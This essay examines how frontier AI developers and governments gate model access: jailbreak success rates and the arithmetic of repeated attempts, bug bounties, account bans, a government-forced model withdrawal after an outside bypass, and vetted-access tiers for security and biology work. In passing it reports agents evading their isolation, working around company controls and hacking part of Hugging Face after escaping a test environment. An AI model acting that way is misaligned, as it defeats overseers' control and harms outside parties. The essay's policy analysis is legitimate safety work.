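Many testers measure a gate by how long experts take to get past it, and that time has grown. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reviewed two years of testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The experts still got past every system they tested, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that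 protection varied between companies.

The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are also in hours, well short of the several days of expert attack that Anthropic wanted Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the tests may have covered different subjects and given the experts different access.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, and independent red teams found no critical way past the safeguards either, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*. After launch, a thousand users could put in about as much time by trying for one hour each.

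Amazon's researchers found a minor bypass in June. This is consistent with the bounty result, because the bounty concerned universal jailbreaks and could miss smaller flaws. Anthropic had repaired the bypass by the time FAR.AI tested the model in July.

People also disagree about what counts as a break. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging its own gate, but its defence is fair if accurate, because a jailbreak matters only if it gives the attacker something useful.

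### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports a different measure, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, 1.4% of chemical attempts and 2.9% of biological attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%.

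These rates sound low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. For GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical requests, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is 0.986^20, or about 75%, so the attacker has about a 25% chance of at least one success. The next table applies the formula to both models' chemical results.

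| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra (1.4% each) | Gemini 4 Neon (5.7% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 69% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 76% | over 99% |

A fourfold difference in success rate per attempt matters a lot at 20 attempts but little after several hundred, when attackers at either rate have almost certainly succeeded. A low rate mainly gives the operator time to notice the attack.

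Real attempts are rarely independent, though. Someone who rewords the same idea 20 times may fail 20 times for the same reason, in which case the formula overstates the attacker's chances. This is why FAR.AI discounted near-duplicates in its cost estimates. If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones, and the formula understates the attacker's chances.

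Results also depend on the attacker's skill. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke through. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have tried only a few times, but the gap suggests that most participants had a success rate below 2.8% and the best had a higher one. The rate also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

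A single success may also not help an attacker much. If a project needs ten answers and the attacker has to break the gate separately for each, a 1.4% success rate means about 700 attempts on average. A universal jailbreak takes hard work to find, but the attacker can then reuse it. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

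Account bans limit k, the number of attempts an attacker can make from one account. If an operator closes an account after five failed attempts, one account gives an attacker about a 7% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% against Gemini 4 Neon, using the chemical rates. An attacker would need four accounts to make 20 attempts, and getting them could be harder than the jailbreak if each one requires a different verified identity.

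OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that its monitoring flags as risky, and businesses that use its API can label their own users so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. FAR.AI's cost estimates leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts, so they may be too low where the operator enforces bans well. Bans are most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because the operator can detect failed attempts. Once the attacker finds one that the classifiers don't recognise, there may be no more failed attempts to detect.

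## Who operates the gate on a closed model, and who can order it shut?

The developer of a closed model makes nearly all the decisions about its gate. It chooses when to launch, what the classifiers block, whom to ban and when to switch the service off, mostly under rules it wrote itself. But a government can overrule it. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, although the United States had no licensing system for AI models.

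### Who decides inside the company

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage. The table is based on a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
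|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

Staff use is already a large step, because at this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version has. It can also pause staff use, as it did with a new model in July after incidents in which the model deliberately worked around the company's controls.

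The company's leaders make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

Anthropic's former policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gave its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the final decision, while OpenAI's safety group only gives advice. Both policies kept the decision inside the company. This matters more as lawmakers begin to build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements, because a law that requires a company to follow its own framework is no stricter than that framework.

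A company can also rewrite its framework or reorganise the people who apply it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and told The Next Web that research leaders for areas such as cyber and biology all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Under either account, OpenAI didn't need anyone else's permission to make the change.

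Developers set their own classifier thresholds too. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards, and chose an unusually wide safety margin. A developer can tighten its threshold quickly when someone finds a jailbreak, or loosen it when customers complain, and outsiders may not notice the loosening.

### Who can halt a model

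Many developers promise in writing to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these commitments. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. One reason was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the cost and delay to research as great, and puts the computing power used for monitoring at roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use.

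The same document gives staff a rule for urgent alerts. If monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a sensible default when they are uncertain.

OpenAI has since built a central system for research jobs, called the Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if researchers did not write a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room goes down, the output of frontier models also stops.

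However, the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the team overran it by about two hours.

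### When a cloud company serves the model

Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own apps and API, and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This is still a closed release, but the cloud company holds the customer's account and runs the service they use, so it helps operate the gate. It may know who a customer is when Anthropic doesn't, and it can stop serving a model on its own platform.

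Changes can take longer when companies share the work of operating a gate. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July and to the three cloud platforms later, so a business that had bought the model through Amazon waited longer for the same repaired version.

It also makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a thief uses a shopping app built on a model that one company made and another hosts. The app's owner sees the thief's account, the host sees the app's traffic, and the developer knows the most about what its classifiers miss. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, inference providers (companies that host and run models) and businesses that build on them to secure the systems they control. That is a good starting point, but it would work only if they also had to share what they see, because each sees only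 part of what happens.

Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5, and its researchers found the bypass that led to the shutdown. A company that hosts a model has the engineers to test it and a strong reason to do so, because attackers may use its service. But someone with less at stake still needs to check its findings.

### A review without a veto

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before sharing them with other trusted partners.

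All of this was voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that 30 days was a maximum, companies didn't have to wait for the tests to finish, and the order gave the government no power to block a launch. Companies still had a commercial reason to take part, because federal agencies, banks and hospitals might prefer a model the government had examined.

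The order therefore gave officials a way to learn about a model before launch. It didn't cover what they could do if a model that was already public alarmed them. That problem arose with Fable 5 ten days later.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor when Fable 5 launched on 9 June. The two had fought over a Pentagon contract, and security agencies were uneasy about the growing number of companies with access to Mythos, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

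Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials and then with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the problem came up by chance on a call about something else. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, Politico, 2026) says Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

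The two sides describe the next day differently. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett that they spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, with several tense calls to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand to fix the bypass or withdraw the models came without warning, and that the Commerce Department then set a 90-minute deadline. Both accounts could be true. Even a full day was probably too short to retrain and test a classifier, so Anthropic could do little but withdraw the model or refuse.

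On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

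The order didn't mention American users, but they lost both models too, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time. A developer that can't tell which users a narrow order covers can obey it only by cutting off many others as well.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Other officials gave a more immediate reason. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so (ANI, *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). A senior official interviewed by Lawrence blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns and said it had damaged trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's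 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and the jailbreak minor.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

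That conclusion served Anthropic's interests, but it also had some outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also says the government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

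The government was concerned about more than the flaws in the report. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press accounts that officials had heard the method gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Comparing models on the flaws Amazon found can't completely rule this out, because the same method might have worked on harder tasks. Officials also had reason to doubt Anthropic's assurances, since outsiders had found a way past the safeguards within two days of launch.

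On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about how dangerous the bypass was. But officials didn't have its comparisons on 12 June, so a pause of a few days to run them would have been easy to defend. It is much harder to justify keeping Fable 5 offline until July over a result that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce.

### The return

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. A plausible reason for this order is that officials could read the list of Mythos 5 users, whereas Fable 5's safety depended on classifiers they had come to doubt.

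Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier, which almost always blocked Amazon's technique. In effect, the government had moved a classifier threshold. Blocking what Anthropic considered routine defensive work also meant flagging more of programmers' harmless coding requests.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after the department assessed the risk the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The president's order, issued four weeks earlier, gave the government no power to approve a model.

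Anthropic also made promises beyond the voluntary review. It would give officials early access to the safeguards as well as important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

### Is access to a model an export?

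Lutnick's order relied on an unusual reading of export law. That law normally covers sending goods, software or technical information abroad, but it also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. The Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as a release of this kind.

But a user of Fable 5 only sends a question and receives an answer. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought existing law didn't allow it.

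Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best reply to this: a foreign laboratory could copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay argues against this reply because engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. In addition, the provision Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, while his order covered every foreign national.

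Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The legal question still matters to cloud companies because, on a broad reading of the order, any of them might need a licence before foreign customers could use a powerful model or foreign employees could maintain the machines that run it. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the department was concerned only with models that have strong offensive abilities.

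### GPT-5.6 Sol and the August tests

The government was gentler with OpenAI. It asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, although it judged that the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but objected to making it "the long-term default".

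This was formally a request, but refusing would have been risky for OpenAI because a competitor had just lost its two newest models. The restriction was short, and by mid-July outside researchers could test GPT-5.6 Sol through the ordinary API. Until then, the administration decided who could use a closed model, which is normally the developer's decision.

The administration finished its framework for testing models' hacking abilities by the deadline in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the tests remained voluntary and that officials were discussing what to do next. The framework gives developers a regular way to have a model examined before launch, but it doesn't settle whether a company can safely refuse a request like the one OpenAI received.

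### Should a government have this power?

The best argument for giving governments power over release is that the people a model could hurt have no say in the developer's decision. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, while the developer may lose only some of its reputation. So developers have too little reason to wait, particularly when a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public when Fable 5 came out, so every week offline was expensive. A rule that binds every company also helps the careful ones, because they lose less business by waiting.

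Governments may also know things developers don't, such as what foreign intelligence services are trying to do. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for binding rules, although large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a smaller competitor.

The events of June are a good argument against giving officials this power without clear limits. The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department hadn't published the level of ability or the kind of jailbreak that would trigger controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order had no interagency review and didn't need one.

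Secrecy also makes unfair treatment hard to detect. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". The dispute over the Pentagon contract doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, but without published criteria, neither side could show whether the officials had treated Anthropic differently from a company they liked.

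The shutdown also hurt defenders, because organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks. Attackers could still use other models, including Kimi K2.7, which a US export order couldn't withdraw. A shutdown is worthwhile when a model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, so an official should first check the model's capability gain, which is how much it lets attackers do beyond what existing tools allow.

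### A licensing regulator

One alternative is a regulator that licenses powerful models under published rules. The idea predates the June dispute, as OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent to a US government agency, has a section on registration and licensing for highly capable models. Licensing would replace a sudden letter with a known procedure. It could also delay useful models, and the regulator would have to compete for experts with companies that pay far more.

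Some of the benefits don't require a new agency. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish the technical limits that concern it, so that every developer knows them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding.

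A licence granted before launch wouldn't have prevented the June dispute, though. Fable 5 had been through extensive testing, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within two days of its release. So a regulator would also need the power to act after launch, and that power needs the strictest limits. The regulator should have to publish its criteria in advance and give the developer written reasons. An emergency order should expire after a few days unless the regulator can justify it to a court or an independent panel.

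The regulator should also be able to order measures short of a shutdown. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have asked Anthropic to make its cyber classifiers flag more requests while the company tested the bypass and trained a better repair. Programmers would have had more harmless requests blocked for a few weeks, but Legion LegalTech could have kept using the model.

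## Who may use a model with fewer safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for users they have vetted, because those safeguards also hinder people who defend computers or study diseases for a living. These exceptions grew quickly during 2026. In April, only about 50 outside organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos model. By November, volunteers who maintain open-source software could apply for it with a passport, a phone and a paid Claude plan, though their access would come with tighter cyber safeguards than the most trusted organisations have.

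### Why developers make exceptions

Many defenders were facing high refusal rates on all the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The site's responders couldn't use frontier models to deal with the break-in, as Alex Goller of the security company Illumio pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

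OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the outer filters removed. Removing the filters made little difference because the model's refusal training still blocked nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

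One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and reads a browser's saved cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, and the other models refused. A penetration tester might need that program, but so might a thief trying to take over someone's accounts. Once a model answers requests like this, its safety depends heavily on who can use it.

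### Judging the user as well as the request

Wybitul argues that identity should decide these borderline cases because refusal training and classifiers rely only on the user's own words. Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the knowledge for honest users too.

In Wybitul's scheme, the developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology. A classifier assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the credential for that category. Everyday questions and general programming would need no credential. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need an organisational email address and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for the institution. Companies that already verify identities would do these checks. The system would still refuse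 clearly harmful requests from any user.

If the classifier labels an answer high-risk with high confidence, the system refuses an unverified user and shows which credential is missing. If the confidence is lower, the model keeps answering and the system logs the exchange for review. That review would come too late if a single answer could cause the harm.

Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model, since a small separate classifier may not be able to interpret what a stronger model writes. During training, a small module would learn only from examples in one risky field, and a gate would learn to switch it on whenever the model needed that knowledge. Switching on the module would trigger the credential check. Researchers have trained specialised modules in smaller models, but this design is still theoretical and would need testing in a large one.

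Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes don't depend on that design. The companies mostly vet a user in advance and then loosen the safeguards on that user's account.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 large organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to let defenders find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals.

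In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations across more than 15 countries to its AI security programme, including power, water and healthcare companies. By then, participants had found over 10,000 high-severity flaws in their own code, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

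Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a wider release needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that Anthropic knew of no developer that had built them. Fable 5 launched a week later with safeguards that still blocked defenders, and Axios reported that Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering exceptions more widely.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic opened Mythos to ordinary applicants in October through its Cyber Verification Program. Before that, the program covered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2, the version released in November. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

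| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations with staff who test systems by attacking them | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic asks for | Proof of identity, a description of the work, basic account security | Also evidence of security work, background checks on staff and tighter control of devices | Also authority to test such systems and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough |
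| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. The US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access, and Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into that tier.

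Some activities stay off limits at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers still apply to a verified penetration tester. Anthropic generally requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the program without data retention.

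Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A customer's administrators choose which staff get access. On Anthropic's developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

The woman who maintains the shop's website could apply for Defense Access as an individual and get help checking whether the flaw affects the site. She couldn't get help developing a full exploit, because that requires Red Team Access. If the shop is her client rather than her employer, she would also need separate approval to work on a customer's system. The application for that approval calls for a company officer's sign-off, which suits a security firm better than a freelancer.

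### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI opened its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to individuals earlier. It introduced the scheme in February 2026 and in April began expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI didn't treat all verified users alike. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

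The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI gives these conditions.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Adults and organisations | Businesses; a few individuals have access as exceptions | Daybreak Red organisations |
| What OpenAI checks | Identity and a hardware security key for individuals; the planned work and security capabilities for organisations | The same kinds of evidence, with stronger verification and access controls | The organisation's security setup, including which network addresses it connects from |
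| What it unlocks | Fewer refusals on several general models, up to GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's specialised model for finding flaws and writing exploits |

Blue users get the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, so the exception applies mainly to older ones. Daybreak is off by default even after approval, and in OpenAI's coding app the user turns it on before making a request. This is a sensible precaution because most of a security team's questions don't need Daybreak.

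OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to offer it to the rest over the following weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model comes with stricter account security and extra monitoring. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk.

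All Daybreak users must work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. In May, OpenAI was still blocking verified users' requests for credential theft, malware deployment and ways to hide an intrusion, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. The cookie request that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered in August comes close to credential theft. The difference is whether the user has permission, which OpenAI can't tell from the request.

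Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no record of requests. A company can't secure access by signing a contract. OpenAI also controls who keeps access, and it gave existing individual users until 1 October to add a hardware key or lose access.

The two developers also loosen their safeguards differently. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around Mythos but not the model itself. OpenAI trains a separate model to refuse less for its most sensitive cyber work. A thief who got into an account with that model would face far fewer refusals, so OpenAI has to rely more on account security and monitoring.

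### Exceptions for biologists

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some life science researchers. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have contracts with it. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences*.

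In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it set up a Mythos programme with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An independent maintainer can get Mythos for security work with a photo ID, but an independent biologist has no comparable option.

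### What if a verified user is malicious or hacked?

The most serious objection to trusted access is that a qualified tester can still attack a company that never hired them. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Approval is closer to what a developer needs to know than the tester's qualifications are, but Anthropic has to trust the customer to follow the rule. Anthropic also lets organisations attest to their own security controls.

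Criminals can also steal a vetted user's account, and the risk grows with the number of accounts. If each account had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an organisation with 25 accounts would have a 22% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99^25), and an organisation with 75 would have a 53% chance. Limits on user numbers therefore reduce this risk even when every user is honest. Hardware keys make a stolen password much less useful, and Anthropic's rule that customers replace API keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works.

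A better reply is to give people the model's results without access to the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches but doesn't let them ask for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user has little opportunity to steer the model. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, though, so the tool's safety depends on how well it checks that customers own the code they scan.

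Vetting who an applicant is doesn't stop a model from doing something an honest user never intended. Goller told Infosecurity Magazine that the important controls are in the customer's own systems, which should limit what an AI agent can reach. OpenAI gives its customers similar advice. Vetting should therefore also cover how the applicant will contain the model.

### Does vetting shut out small and foreign defenders?

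O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start that gating gives defenders but objects that it goes to companies that can afford the compliance work. Those companies depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget. The maintainers then have to deal with the flaws that other people's AI tools find.

This objection is strong against GPT-6 Cyber, which independent maintainers can't apply for, but weaker against the lower tiers, where both companies accept individuals. Anthropic also accepts smaller testing firms for Red Team Access if they have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and can provide a redacted report or similar evidence. These requirements would still exclude a talented newcomer.

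Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Open-source maintainers can apply for credits, but OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Credits cover use of the model but not the hours volunteers spend checking its findings and fixing the code. Maintainers often need patches more than exploits, so paying organisations to supply finished patches may help them more than a model account would.

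Foreign defenders face a different obstacle. After the June shutdown, a group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic's international partners were still waiting, according to Digit.fyi. Specialized Access still involves the US government. According to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to hand over access.

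These concerns are reasonable, since a government could force a local company to share its account. But they mean that an honest hospital might be refused because of its country. A tool that returns only patches would help here too, because the hospital could fix its systems without anyone there having direct access to the model.

### Who decides what counts as defence?

Under trusted access, a private company decides whose work is legitimate. Anthropic may turn away organisations whose main business isn't defence, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a rejected applicant would find it hard to dispute OpenAI's judgement on that.

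The companies also have commercial interests in these decisions. Anthropic sells Claude Security while deciding which other security firms may build products on Mythos. It accepts applications for products that do not give customers the model's raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. Although the safety reason is sound and there is no sign that Anthropic has used the rule against a competitor, a competitor would still have reason to want someone else to decide.

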